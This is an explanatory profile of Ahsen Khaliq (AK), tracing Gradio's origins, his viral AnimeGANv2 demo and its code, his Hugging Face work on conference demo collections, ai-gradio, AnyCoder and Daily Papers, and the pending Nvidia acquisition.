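# Ahsen Khaliq (AK): from demos of machine-learning papers to Hugging Face

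## Who is Ahsen Khaliq, and what is a runnable demo of a research paper?

Ahsen Khaliq, who goes by AK online, works at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts machine-learning models, datasets and pages about papers. Khaliq became known for building demos, which are web pages where a visitor can give a model an input, such as a photograph, and see its output without installing anything. Khaliq also picks out new research papers and posts them daily on X (formerly Twitter) and on Hugging Face's Daily Papers page. Many of these are preprints, papers that researchers release before peer review, in this field usually on the server arXiv. In 2021 Khaliq joined Gradio, a start-up with a tool for building demos, and moved to Hugging Face when it bought Gradio that December. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for X accounts that regularly share new preprints with a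 large audience and do not focus on self-promotion. They found only two, one of which was AK's.

The work appears under three usernames: akhaliq on Hugging Face, AK391 on the code-sharing site GitHub and @_akhaliq on X. The first two accounts use each other's code. One of AK391's short scripts loads akhaliq's demo of AnimeGANv2, a model that redraws photographs in the style of Japanese animation, and one of akhaliq's demos installs a library, ai-gradio, directly from AK391's account. Anyone can use public code, so this doesn't prove that the accounts belong to the same person, but together with the shared initials it makes a coincidence seem very unlikely. The X account has the same display name as the Hugging Face profile, AK, and the same username apart from an underscore.

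The full name comes from Abubakar Abid, one of Gradio's founders, who thanked "the amazing Ahsen Khaliq who joined our company this year" when announcing the sale for Hugging Face (2021). On Hugging Face, akhaliq belongs to the organisations of both Hugging Face and Gradio, and AK appears next to Abid among the members of Hugging Face's *Gradio Community*. The matching surname, initials and employer are enough to treat Ahsen Khaliq, akhaliq and AK as one person.

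### Why a new paper was hard to try

A machine-learning paper typically describes a model, reports its scores on standard tests and prints a few sample outputs. In 2021, a reader who wanted to try the model on other input first had to find the code, if the researchers had released any. The reader also needed the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves and without which the code cannot produce results. If the researchers had published only the code, the reader had to repeat the training, which for a large model is too expensive to do out of curiosity.

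A reader who had both still had to get them running. Hugging Face's *VQGAN-CLIP Overview*, which covers a tool that makes images from a written description, shows the work involved. The user sets up a separate Python environment, so that the tool's libraries do not clash with others on the same machine, and installs version 1.9.0 of PyTorch, the library that runs the network, in a build that matches a particular release of Nvidia's graphics software. Owners of an AMD card check whether AMD's equivalent supports their card, install it, add their user account to a system group and install a different build of PyTorch. Without a graphics card, the program runs on the computer's ordinary processor and prints a warning, because a network's output takes an enormous number of multiplications, which a graphics processor does many at a time and an ordinary processor does slowly.

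A specialist could do this in an afternoon if all went well, but someone who did not program could not do it. In *Quick, beautiful web UIs for ML apps*, a 2022 episode of the podcast Practical AI, Abid recalled reading papers and struggling with "malformed" code repositories while doing a doctorate at Stanford.

The "GAN" in VQGAN-CLIP and AnimeGANv2 stands for generative adversarial network, an image generator trained in competition with a second network. The generator turns its input into a picture, and the second network estimates whether each picture in a mixture of real and generated ones is real. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the second network's weights to improve its estimates, and the generator's weights so that its pictures more often pass as real. Over many rounds, the generator's output comes to resemble the real pictures. The second network is then no longer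 needed, and anyone with the generator's code and trained weights can make pictures with it, whereas the same code with random weights would produce noise.

### From a Python function to a web page

Researchers could spare their readers all this by putting the model on a website themselves. Abid said on Practical AI that, before Gradio, this took a web framework, a container system to package the program, shell scripts, a hosting provider, a database and the three languages of web pages (HTML, CSS and JavaScript). Few people who train models know all of these or want to learn them.

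Gradio, an open-source Python library, replaces the list with a few lines in the language that machine-learning researchers already use. The developer supplies a function, an input type and an output type. For a model that redraws photographs, a minimal version looks like this, where `model` stands for code that loads the network and its weights:

```python
import gradio as gr

def redraw(photo):
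    return model(photo)

gr.Interface(fn=redraw, inputs="image", outputs="image").launch()
```

When the developer writes "image", Gradio draws a box where a visitor can drop a picture and a second box for the result. When the visitor submits a photograph, the browser sends it to the machine running the program. Gradio converts the file into the grid of numbers that the function takes as input, calls the function, converts the returned numbers back into a picture and displays it. If the developer had written "text" or "audio" instead, the page would have had a text field or a sound recorder, and the rest of the program would have stayed the same. Daniel Whitenack, a host of Practical AI, got a page for a question-answering model running with ten lines of code, three of them blank.

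*Gradio* (Abid, Abdalla and colleagues, 2019) describes the original design, in which the developer also had to state which machine-learning framework the model used. One permitted answer was "an arbitrary Python function", and this became the general case. Gradio therefore needs no information about the model itself, so someone with no part in the research can wrap a published model in a web page as easily as its authors can, provided the code and weights are public.

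By default the program runs on the developer's own computer, and one extra setting produces a public link. Abid and colleagues had Gradio open an encrypted tunnel between that computer and the web, which carries a visitor's input to the model and the output back. The visitor needs only a browser, even one on a phone, but the page works only while the developer's computer stays on and connected. The links are also short-lived by design. They lasted about six hours according to *Gradio*, an early post on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, and up to 72 hours according to the notes to a later Talk Python podcast episode. That suits a colleague who has promised to look at the demo this week, but is of little use to someone who finds the paper a month later.

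A Space solves this by hosting the demo at a lasting address on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face began offering Spaces in October 2021. The developer uploads the program's files, and the demo goes online. Hosting on an ordinary processor is free for smaller demos, and developers pay for a graphics processor if the model needs one. Anyone can read the code and its history of changes, so a programmer can check how the demo calls the model, or copy the demo and change it. The page for Hugging Face's *AnimeGANv2*, for example, lists 208 revisions, shows that the program runs on a T4 (a data-centre graphics card from Nvidia), and has a staff badge next to akhaliq's name.

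With these parts in place, people can run a paper's model as well as read about it. A typical entry in an early issue of Gradio's newsletter covers MT3, a model that transcribes recordings of several instruments into musical notation. The entry links to the preprint and, directly below, to akhaliq's Space and the Space's code. Hugging Face later arranged with arXiv to show links to demos under a tab on each preprint's page. By then, according to Hugging Face, users had built more than 12,000 demos.

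### The doctor who could not run the model

Gradio was first meant for a much smaller audience. In 2019 Abid was a doctoral student at Stanford, working on models for medical images, and needed a doctor he was collaborating with to test one. The doctor did not know Python and could not easily run the model on his own images. Abid wanted a tool that would let the doctor do this in a browser, and recruited three housemates, Ali Abdalla, Ali Abid and Dawood Khan, to build it. They interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers who worked with specialists from other fields. The researchers wanted the tool to support text, images and sound, to provide links they could share without uploading the model anywhere, and to let users alter an input on the page. Many also wanted to share finished models with the general public, which is closer to what Khaliq later did.

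The team then tried the tool on a real collaboration. A researcher and a cardiologist had trained a model to tell from a single frame of a heart ultrasound whether the patient had a pacemaker. Given a random image with a pacemaker and a random image without one, the model gave the higher score to the image with the pacemaker 93% of the time. Until then, the cardiologist had sent new videos in monthly batches, and the researcher had sent back accuracy figures but had never shared the model itself.

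Setting up Gradio took about ten minutes. The cardiologist opened the link and, without prompting, began trying to break the model. He uploaded an ultrasound image that clearly showed a pacemaker, and the model correctly identified it. Then he painted over the pacemaker with the page's drawing tool and resubmitted the image, and the prediction changed to "no pacemaker". Abid and colleagues noted that both men sighed audibly with relief. A model can score well by relying on other features that tend to accompany pacemakers in the training images, but this prediction depended on the pacemaker itself. The cardiologist also found that mirroring an image often changed the answer, and he used a button on the page to send those cases back to the researcher.

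Abid has since told the story on Practical AI as an early sign of what Gradio could do, giving the score as 95% and describing the model as one that "we had built". The 2019 paper, written much closer to the event, gives the lower score and describes the researcher and the cardiologist as participants whom the Gradio team observed. In both versions, the tool already existed and one pair of users tried it for a short time, a limit that Abid and colleagues acknowledged. The test is decent evidence that a specialist with a working page will ask questions that a table of scores doesn't answer, but it can't show how much Gradio improves models in general.

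Abid's other examples on the podcast are also anecdotes, but they show what a stranger can add. His younger sister, who had no background in the subject, tried a demo that recognises handwritten digits and drew a single dot. As he recalled, the model classified it as a seven. She thought it should have declined to answer, which is an active research topic. Abid also described image classifiers that correctly label a bride in Western dress but label a bride from Pakistan or India as "costume" or "performance". A few tries like these can show that a failure exists, but finding out how often it happens requires a systematic test.

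Gradio's founders took longer to settle on a business. Arash Afrakhteh, an investor whose firm Pear backed them from the start, remembers that they first proposed to speed up the collection and labelling of training data. In *Looking back at PearX S19 alum Gradio’s journey*, he says they ran pilots with companies that handled legal contracts and financial records, won larger clients such as Wells Fargo, and only later turned to an open-source approach. But Abid and colleagues were already describing the library as open source in June 2019, so the free tool most likely existed throughout while the founders looked for something to sell.

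By December 2021, when Hugging Face bought the company, Abid counted more than 300,000 demos built with Gradio's free tool since its release. In early April 2025 he wrote in a Hugging Face post that more than one million developers were using it each month. By then people were using it for more than research demos. His examples of software built on Gradio included Automatic1111, a popular interface for generating images on one's own computer, and LLaMA-Factory, a program for further training of language models.

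The first number is a running total of pages and the second is a monthly count of people who build them, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. Between those two dates, Campus Technology's *Hugging Face Gradio 5 Offers AI-Powered App Creation and Enhanced Security* (2024) cites company figures of over 470,000 applications and more than two million monthly users. If "applications" meant the same thing as "demos" did in 2021, Gradio would have added fewer than 200,000 in almost three years of booming interest in AI, which is hard to believe. The later count may have included only applications hosted by Hugging Face. For 2026, Trendshift's *gradio-app/gradio* lists 523 code contributors and 43,900 GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark or endorse a project.

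## How did the AnimeGANv2 demo and others like it work, and why did they spread?

In May 2022, KDnuggets' *Top 10 Machine Learning Demos* called AnimeGANv2 the most popular application on Spaces. Khaliq had got the demo running six months earlier, on 6 or 7 November 2021, about a month after Hugging Face began offering Spaces. Hugging Face's history of the Space starts on 6 November, when the site's software created a nearly empty project. The demo was working by 7 November, when bryandlee, the programmer whose version of the model it runs, added a line of thanks for it to the README (the notes that accompany the code).

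bryandlee thanked "ak92501", which isn't one of the three usernames above. It was a Twitter account. A month later the maker of another model thanked the same account for a demo that sits under akhaliq on Hugging Face, so it was very probably Khaliq's Twitter name at the time. The akhaliq account itself is no longer in doubt: the changes to Khaliq's *AnimeGANv1*, a sister demo, carry the signature "Ahsen Khaliq".

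### Who made the model

The demo used a model that other people had developed. *AnimeGAN* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2020) describes the original version, which combines a GAN with neural style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the look of another while keeping its content. Jie Chen was at Wuhan University, and Gang Liu and Xin Chen were at Hubei University of Technology.

Xin Chen released the second version in August 2020. The first tended to add fine-grained noise that wasn't in the photograph, which Xin Chen blames, on the AnimeGANv2 project page, on the way the network rescaled its intermediate values. The first version rescaled each channel (roughly, each visual feature the network picks up) separately. The second rescales all the channels together, which keeps local noise from building up. Xin Chen also cut the generator from 15.8 to 8.6 megabytes. A network that small needs little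 computing per picture, which helps when many people are waiting to use one machine, and KDnuggets praised the demo for its speed.

For the anime look, Xin Chen used 1,752 film frames from *The Wind Rises*, 1,445 from *Your Name* and *Weathering with You*, and 1,284 from *Paprika*. The ordinary photographs in AnimeGAN's training set were all landscapes. According to the notes to *A Tensorflow implementation of AnimeGAN for fast photo animation* on GitHub, anyone who wants to redraw people should add at least 3,000 photographs of people and retrain the model. Xin Chen's GitHub README for the second version still describes it as a tool for landscape photos and videos.

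By February 2021 bryandlee had rewritten AnimeGANv2 for PyTorch, and Xin Chen thanks bryandlee for this in the README. bryandlee then published several sets of weights for faces, including "Face Portrait v2" on 17 October 2021, three weeks before Khaliq's demo. The demo's name is a little misleading, because it processes a visitor's selfie with a network Xin Chen designed but uses bryandlee's portrait weights instead of the ones Xin Chen trained on landscapes and film frames.

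### From a photograph to an anime portrait

Other users copied Khaliq's program, and their copies on Hugging Face show how it worked. Without the page's text and sample pictures, and with shorter labels, it comes to this:

```python
import torch
import gradio as gr

repo = "AK391/animegan2-pytorch:main"
model2 = torch.hub.load(repo, "generator", pretrained=True)
model1 = torch.hub.load(repo, "generator", pretrained="face_paint_512_v1")
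face2paint = torch.hub.load(repo, "face2paint", size=512)

def inference(img, ver):
    if ver == "version 2":
        return face2paint(model2, img)
    return face2paint(model1, img)

gr.Interface(
    fn=inference,
    inputs=[gr.Image(type="pil"), gr.Radio(["version 1", "version 2"])],
    outputs=gr.Image(type="pil"),
).launch()
```

The `repo` line points to the model's code in AK391's copy of bryandlee's GitHub project. The next two lines download the generator, once with the default portrait weights, which the page offers as version 2, and once with the older set. `torch.hub` is PyTorch's tool for fetching a published model in one line, and a user called xhlulu had made bryandlee's code work with it. The next line fetches `face2paint`, a function that takes a generator and a photograph and returns a picture. All this happens once, when the program starts.

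The `inference` function runs each time a visitor submits a photograph. It checks which version the visitor chose and passes the photograph to `face2paint` with the matching generator. The final lines define the Gradio interface, which has an upload box, two buttons for choosing the version and a box for the result.

What `face2paint` does is easiest to see in another copy on Hugging Face. It looks like an earlier state of the program, since it downloads bryandlee's code and weights by hand instead of through `torch.hub` and spells out the function line by line:

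1. Gradio resizes the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which makes 786,432 numbers in all.
2. The function doubles each number and subtracts 1, because the generator works with values between −1 and 1.
3. The generator turns this grid into a new one.
4. The function halves the new numbers, adds 0.5, cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, and converts the grid back into a picture.

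A red value of 0.75, for example, goes into the generator as 0.5. If the generator returns −0.2 at that spot, the finished picture has a red value of 0.4 there. Only the third step does any drawing, and the others convert between the picture file's format and the network's. The function can also place the original photograph next to the result, but Khaliq switched that option off.

On the page, Khaliq asks for a cropped portrait "for best results", as one would expect with weights made for faces. Arrows on the buttons mark version 1 as more stylised but less robust than version 2, which presumably means that it changes a face more but works on fewer photographs. One user who reworked the demo on Hugging Face also recommended a bright picture with no filter already on it. Visitors without a suitable photograph could click on a sample, and the Space's files include portraits with names such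 as "beyonce", "elon" and "groot".

Khaliq therefore contributed the web page, the samples, the advice and a copy of the code for the page to load, which took a few dozen lines. People could already try AnimeGAN in a browser. SoraNews24's *AI GAN project from Wuhan students turns photos or videos into gorgeous* (2020) links to a test page for the first version, which the writer tried. Khaliq's page offered two sets of newer weights made for portraits.

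The text below the demo links to bryandlee's code and shows sample pictures from it, but doesn't name Jie Chen, Gang Liu or Xin Chen, who devised the method. To find that out, a visitor had to follow the link and read bryandlee's notes, which point to the original project. Khaliq's announcement on Product Hunt, a site where people present new software, has two links, one to bryandlee's code and one to the demo.

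### How many people used it

The best measure of the demo's popularity is the number of likes on its Space. KDnuggets counted 515 in May 2022, and Hugging Face showed about 1,340 by May 2025 and about 1,350 by June 2026, with the demo still running. More than a third of the likes thus came in the first six months, and hardly any have come in the past year or so. Likes understate the audience, because visitors need an account to leave one but not to use the demo. The Space's 208 revisions are a record of its upkeep. Khaliq and two other contributors made all of them within the first year, the latest around the middle of 2022.

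The only figure for the number of visitors is an estimate from Abid, who led the Gradio team. On Practical AI in 2022, he described an AnimeGAN demo that "someone built" with Gradio, hosted on Spaces and released on Twitter, where it went viral. He said thousands of people had used it, then corrected this to "maybe tens of thousands", and recalled that they tried it on profile pictures, pets and everyday objects. He may well have seen usage figures, but he was speaking from memory and gave no source.

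Abid didn't name the builder either. I̶t is almost certainly Khaliq, and the best evidence is Gradio's own code.

Gradio later adopted an AnimeGANv2 example with the label "Recreate the viral AnimeGAN image transformation demo". The example loads the model from AK391's copy and reuses Khaliq's description word for word and two of the sample portraits. Other AnimeGAN Spaces are far less popular than Khaliq's AnimeGANv2 demo. His AnimeGANv1 has 12 likes, and the most popular version by anyone else seems to be nateraw's *animegan-v2-for-videos*, with 146.

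### Copies and variations

Other people began building on the model within days. On 9 November 2021, three days after Khaliq's Space appeared, AdamGustavsson (2021) made *AnimeganV2Webcam*, a version that takes its picture from a webcam. Its history for that day includes an attempt to remove the background before the model redraws the face, and then a note that it "didnt work".

Many later copies changed very little. Hugging Face lets users duplicate a Space and labels the result, so one user's AnimeGANv2 is marked as a duplicate of akhaliq's. Dev18's *image-anime* is a duplicate of Gradio's example, which is itself a copy. Another user raised the picture size from 512 to 1,024 pixels and removed the choice of version, but left in the line that loads version 2, so the program downloads a model it never uses.

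Several of these programs still fetch the model from AK391's account, so if Khaliq deleted that copy of the code, they would probably fail the next time they had to download it. Programmers can also reuse the demo without copying its code. The AK391 script mentioned earlier, *New AnimeganV2* (2022), loads the whole Space into a new page with a single line.

### ArcaneGAN, music and other demos

Khaliq made demos of many other models in the same way. The model most similar to AnimeGANv2 is ArcaneGAN, which redraws a face in the style of the animated series *Arcane* and was made by a developer called Sxela. In the model's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Sxela thanks ak92501, Khaliq's username, for the demo on 9 December 2021. Five days later Sxela added their own Space for video, and KDnuggets chose that version for its top ten. Khaliq's portrait demo, *ArcaneGAN*, has 761 likes and 232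 revisions.

Khaliq's posts on Product Hunt cover a wider range of demos. One splits a music recording into vocals and accompaniment. Real-ESRGAN enlarges and sharpens pictures, and Paint Transformer rebuilds a picture out of brush strokes. VQGAN+CLIP and CLIP Guided Diffusion make images from a written description. A demo of the text generator GPT-Neo was on Gradio Hub, a collection of demos on Gradio's site, where Khaliq invited readers to add theirs.

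Each demo takes one input that needs no preparation, such as a photograph, a song or a sentence, and returns a result that visitors can judge without expertise. Khaliq also worked from code that others had released. Most of the popular projects on AK391's GitHub profile are copies of other people's repositories, including Paint Transformer and JoJoGAN, another model that restyles faces.

With so many demos, upkeep became a problem. 92jumpman opened a thread, *Runtime Error*, to report that ArcaneGAN had stopped working, and someone there noticed that "a LOT" of akhaliq's Spaces had errors at the time. 92jumpman said they had no understanding of Hugging Face but had "LOVED" using the demo, so it had reached at least one person well outside the field.

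### Why people passed the pictures on

None of these sources investigates why the AnimeGANv2 demo spread, so what follows is interpretation. A picture made from one's own face is easy to share because friends know what the person looks like and can see at once how well the model did. Anyone who sees the picture and has a link to the demo can also make their own version from a photograph within a minute. A table of test scores has neither advantage, and even a well-separated vocal track takes some listening to judge.

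Earlier portrait tools fit this explanation. According to Know Your Meme's *Selfie 2 Waifu*, a Twitter user posted a photograph of herself next to an anime version in April 2020, and people began replying with theirs. Synced's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop* (2020) recounts that Toonify Yourself, a page by the independent researchers Justin Pinkney and Doron Adler that turns selfies into cartoon characters, also went viral that September. Toonify had let people do much the same thing as AnimeGAN a year earlier, although Abid said that AnimeGAN's users were interacting with state-of-the-art machine learning, "something that's never been done before". Portrait tools could spread without Gradio or Spaces, but these made them much easier to build, so Khaliq could put a model online within weeks of its weights being released and move on to the next.

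The subject matter can't fully explain why the demos spread, though. AnimeGANv1 also turned portraits into anime but got only 12 likes, perhaps because the AnimeGANv2 page already offered the older weights as an option. Khaliq's Twitter audience probably also helped, but without visitor numbers for each demo, there is no good way to separate its effect from the appeal of the pictures.

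## How did Khaliq join Gradio and Hugging Face, and what work followed?

Khaliq joined Gradio in 2021, probably before the AnimeGANv2 demo went viral. Abid's thank-you in the Hugging Face announcement of 21 December gives the year but not the month. AnimeGANv2 had gone online only about six weeks earlier, and ArcaneGAN followed in December. For either demo to have led to the job, Gradio would have had to notice it and hire Khaliq within those few weeks, while the founders were busy selling the company, an awkward time to hire. Abid also wrote in the announcement that he had got to know Hugging Face's founders "over the past few months", so the sale talks may well have started before the AnimeGANv2 demo existed.

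Abid's wording on Practical AI is weak evidence the other way. He said that "someone" had built the viral demo, which is an odd way to refer to a colleague. Khaliq's other demos may have brought him to Gradio's attention, but Abid's announcement doesn't explain how they met.

### The sale to Hugging Face

In a later Hugging Face post, Abid described Gradio at the time of the sale as five engineers "scattered around the globe". If Abid and the three housemates he had recruited were all still there, Khaliq was the fifth engineer and the only one who wasn't a founder.

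One investor nearly stopped the sale by refusing to sign for weeks. Investors in a start-up often have a contractual right to veto its sale. Abid recalled that pressing the investor made him more stubborn, but that he unexpectedly gave in. The team then signed the papers to shut down the start-up, and Gradio continued as a project of Hugging Face.

Abid's announcement explained what the two sides hoped to gain. Hugging Face already let software engineers use advanced models with a few lines of code, and Gradio would extend this to anyone with a browser. Gradio's team would keep developing the library inside a larger company, and was hiring. The two companies had already worked together, and one of their joint projects, a demo on Spaces, wrote the announcement's first paragraph. The demo takes the names of any two companies and writes the opening of an article about one buying the other. Abid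 left out the reluctant investor and the price, which may be explained by the fact that he was writing on the buyer's blog.

### Demo collections for conferences

Much of Khaliq's documented work in 2022 was getting other people to build demos. For each of several large machine-learning conferences, Hugging Face set up a shared account where participants could post demos of that year's papers and visitors could browse them.

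Some conferences were official partners. CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, offered free and unlimited hosting of Gradio demos on Spaces in its 2022 *Call for Demos*. The organisers expected some people might attend online, and strongly recommended that each demo be either a live website or something people could download and install. Free hosting made a live website much easier for a research group without a public server.

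The collection for ICML 2022, a general machine-learning conference, had no such backing, and Hugging Face stated on its page that it wasn't an official ICML event. Anyone could submit a demo, a trained model or a dataset for any of the conference's papers by 31 July 2022, whether or not they had worked on the paper. Leaderboards ranked the entries by likes, and the top five won a T-shirt, hoodie or mug. Khaliq, under the username akhaliq, corrected a leaderboard link on the page, according to Hugging Face's copy of its source file. Ranking by likes probably favoured papers with an immediately appealing result, such as a restyled photograph, over papers whose main result was a proof.

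Khaliq also approached the makers of individual demos. In a message titled *submit space to cvpr 2022 organization*, he praised a demo, asked its maker to add it to the CVPR collection and mentioned the prizes. He also suggested updating it to a newer version of Gradio, which gave developers more control over the page's layout. Hugging Face hosted the demo for free, but its page has since shown a runtime error.

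He used almost the same wording in *add demo to ECCV 2022 organization*, for another computer-vision conference, and in *add demo to EuroPython 2022 organization* (2022), for a conference of Python programmers. The maker of the EuroPython demo thanked him and added the demo. The collections grew at least partly because Khaliq, as a Hugging Face employee, went through existing demos and asked for them one at a time. One reply isn't enough to tell how often the invitations worked.

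For researchers who had never built a demo, the ICML page included a tutorial based on an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. The researcher writes a function that runs the network on a visitor's picture, and the network returns one score for each of 1,000 categories. The scores can be any numbers, so the function turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

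$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for category $i$, and $p_i$ is the resulting probability. Suppose there were only three categories, with scores of 3 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 1 for "dog". Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to these powers gives 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. Dividing each by the total gives 67% for "cat", 24% for "fox" and 9% for "dog".

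Gradio then displays the three most probable categories. The researcher would need most of this function's code anyway to try the classifier on a new picture, so the extra work is small. For SIGGRAPH Asia 2022, a computer-graphics conference, Hugging Face also offered authors help in a chat channel.

A demo still needs working code and weights, which many papers lack. Hugging Face's project for ICCV 2023, another computer-vision conference, covered all 2,161 accepted papers, whether or not they had code and weights. Authors could find their paper, claim it and discuss it with readers on its page, which also linked to any models, datasets and demos. The conference organisers told anyone with questions to write to Khaliq's address at Hugging Face, which is good evidence that he had a central part in the project.

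His later conference work is harder to trace. His Hugging Face profile, akhaliq, also lists him as a member of the accounts for ICLR 2024, SIGGRAPH Asia 2024 and ICML 2026, but membership alone doesn't show what he did for them.

### ai-gradio

By late 2024, many of the most capable models were available only through their makers' online services. Developers couldn't download the weights, as Khaliq's AnimeGANv2 demo does, and had to send each request to the company's computers. Each company handled requests differently, so a developer who wanted to offer several models had to write separate code for each.

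Khaliq's Python package ai-gradio handles these differences. Ecosyste.ms' *ai-gradio* dates the project to 14 December 2024 and counts 202 GitHub stars by 7 January 2025, a quick start for a package less than a month old. A chat page for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek takes three lines:

```python
import gradio as gr
import ai_gradio

gr.load(name="deepseek:deepseek-chat", src=ai_gradio.registry).launch()
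```

The word before the colon in `name` is the provider, and the rest is the model. Gradio looks up this name in the package's registry, a table of the models it supports, and builds a page that passes the visitor's messages to DeepSeek and displays the replies. To switch providers, the developer changes the name and supplies an access key for the new service.

The package's description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also lists video chat for Google's Gemini models and a coding mode with a live preview. The sample requests for the coding mode are for small programs, such as a to-do list or a countdown timer.

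Khaliq used ai-gradio in his own demos. In Hugging Face's copy of one file, the program selects every model in the registry whose name begins with "deepseek:", lists them in a drop-down menu and turns on the coding mode. A comment in the file attributes the models to Hyperbolic, a different provider. Khaliq probably copied the file he used for Hyperbolic and forgot to change the comment, which suggests that adding a provider took little work.

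### AnyCoder

That file belongs to AnyCoder, Khaliq's best-known recent tool, which writes web applications from plain-English descriptions. It seems to have begun as a chat demo. On 17 November 2024, akhaliq renamed the program from "Openchat" to "Anychat" in *Update README.md* (2024), a change preserved in a copy of AnyCoder. He added a "compare mode" on 30 December, according to Hugging Face's change history for AnyCoder.

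The tool got wider attention in July 2025, when VentureBeat's *Meet AnyCoder, a new Kimi K2 powered tool for fast prototyping* reported that it had "launched". The change history shows that it was already at least half a year old. The new feature was support for Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the week before. Khaliq told VentureBeat that AnyCoder was a "free open source vibe coding app". Vibe coding means describing software to a model and letting it write the code.

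In AnyCoder, a user picks a model from a menu and types a description, such as "a calculator with large buttons". The model writes the code in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and AnyCoder shows the page next to it. The user can edit the code or publish the page. To publish it, they sign in to Hugging Face and let AnyCoder create a Space in their account. The page gets its own public address, and the user owns it and can change it later.

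The user can also give AnyCoder a screenshot of a design, and a model that accepts images will try to write a page that looks like it. If the user enters the address of an existing website, AnyCoder copies the site's text, structure and images and has the model build a new version, with optional instructions such as "add dark mode". By the time of VentureBeat's article, AnyCoder could also publish complete Gradio programs, so people who couldn't write the few lines of Python that Gradio requires could put a demo online. VentureBeat called the tool "a great and compelling place to start" but reported no test of how often the generated applications worked.

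AnyCoder has more likes than any of the older demos discussed above. It had about 2,660 by September 2025 and 3,300 by August 2026, against roughly 1,350 for AnimeGANv2. DeepSite, another tool on Spaces that builds applications from a description, is more popular, with 16,600 likes shown in EMaddox's *Spaces*, a user's collection of links.

VentureBeat described AnyCoder as built entirely with Gradio. By December 2025, however, according to its README, its default interface was written in React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, and the Gradio version was only a backup. Gradio works best for a page that takes an input and shows an output, whereas AnyCoder had become a small programming environment with an editor, a preview and a publishing system. That may be why Khaliq moved away from his own team's library, but the README gives no reason beyond calling the new interface modern.

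### Khaliq's role today and the Nvidia deal

In July 2025, VentureBeat gave Khaliq's title as "ML Growth Lead" and described AnyCoder as a personal project. "Growth" at a software company usually means attracting users and keeping them active, which fits the conference collections. In May 2026, his profile still had a Hugging Face staff label and listed Gradio and several hackathons among his organisations. The Gradio community's activity feed on Hugging Face shows he was also still submitting papers to the site that spring.

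The chipmaker Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced an agreement on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. In *It's official*, Nusca (2026) writes that Nvidia is interested because some of its largest customers are designing their own chips. Nvidia hopes to earn more from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and developers go to Hugging Face to find them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years.

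The part of the announcement most relevant to people who use Khaliq's demos is Huang's (2026) promise, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, that the site would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Huang has since left the top job, at least for now, and Nvidia's results of 17 November name Colette Kress as interim chief executive. But secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatic summary of Nvidia's filing with the US financial regulator, includes a similar commitment, so the promise doesn't rest on his word alone.

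According to the same summary, the price consists of about $11.9 billion in cash for Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to persuade employees to stay. The summary doesn't specify which employees would receive the shares.

The deal had not closed by late October. In *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, Stan (2026) writes that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to harm its rivals, and that Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Huang, Nusca and Stan do not mention Khaliq or Gradio, so the sale's effect on his job is unknown.

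## How did the @_akhaliq account grow, and does it affect which papers are cited?

By October 2023, AK had shared 9,171 different papers on X, according to *Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the *Position* study mentioned at the start. The data for the two accounts it covers begin in December 2018, so AK averaged about five papers a day, or more if he started later. The other account, run by the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki, shared 1,273 papers.

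Weissburg and colleagues say both accounts have many more followers than the accounts studied in earlier research. Reliable, dated follower counts are scarce, so output is the better measure of @_akhaliq's growth.

The posts are short. One from 2026, reproduced in *什么是 AK* ("What is AK") on the news aggregator traeai, gives the paper's title, which starts with the name of a system, SkillOS, followed by the word "paper" and a link. By the end of 2022, the posts were already regular enough for a computer to process. Marginal Revolution's *New entry into the podcast space* quotes a programmer who had written a script to collect a week of AK's posts, follow the arXiv links, extract each paper's introduction and conclusion, and have GPT turn them into a podcast dialogue.

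The clearest change in the format of AK's posts is where they link. Early posts could link only to arXiv or a project's own site. By 2023 Hugging Face had its own pages for individual papers, so Weissburg and colleagues had to search AK's posts for links to both arXiv and Hugging Face.

### From one person's picks to a shared page

Daily Papers, where Hugging Face collects each day's selection, was running by May 2023. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 259 papers on it that month. Hugging Face then let more and more people add papers.

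In July 2024, a Hugging Face employee explained in a discussion thread how to submit a paper "like @akhaliq (AK)" kramp (2024), in *[FEEDBACK] Daily Papers*. Only authors of papers could submit, and the paper had to be less than seven days old. In a guide to the Daily Papers page that September, Hugging Face (2024) said that "AK and researchers from the community" selected the papers. Anyone who had claimed a paper, by linking it to their account as one of its authors, could now submit other people's work too. The time limit later doubled to 14 days, according to Hugging Face's *How we OCR’ed 30,000 papers using Codex, open OCR models and Jobs*.

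In January 2025, Khaliq (AK391) and Niels Rogge asked for a function that would let authors submit papers from a program instead of a form. Their request appears in a forum thread started by kev95 (2025), who kept getting an error message when trying to submit a paper.

Visitors can upvote a paper on its page and comment below it. The votes are very unevenly spread. Du and colleagues found a median of 13 per paper, while the top tenth had at least 52 and the most popular paper had 664. This shows only that voters concentrate on a few papers, but Du and colleagues take it as evidence that votes are a good way to find high-impact work. To test that, they would have needed to compare the votes with something else, such as later citations.

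By September 2024, Daily Papers had featured more than 3,700 papers in a year and had over 12,000 subscribers, who get the new papers by email on weekdays. It had featured more than 10,000 papers in total by November 2025, according to Yakefu in *A Guide to Hugging Face’s Papers Page*. Du and colleagues counted 13,388 papers by April 2026. The monthly number peaked at 923 in October 2025, more than three times the figure for May 2023.

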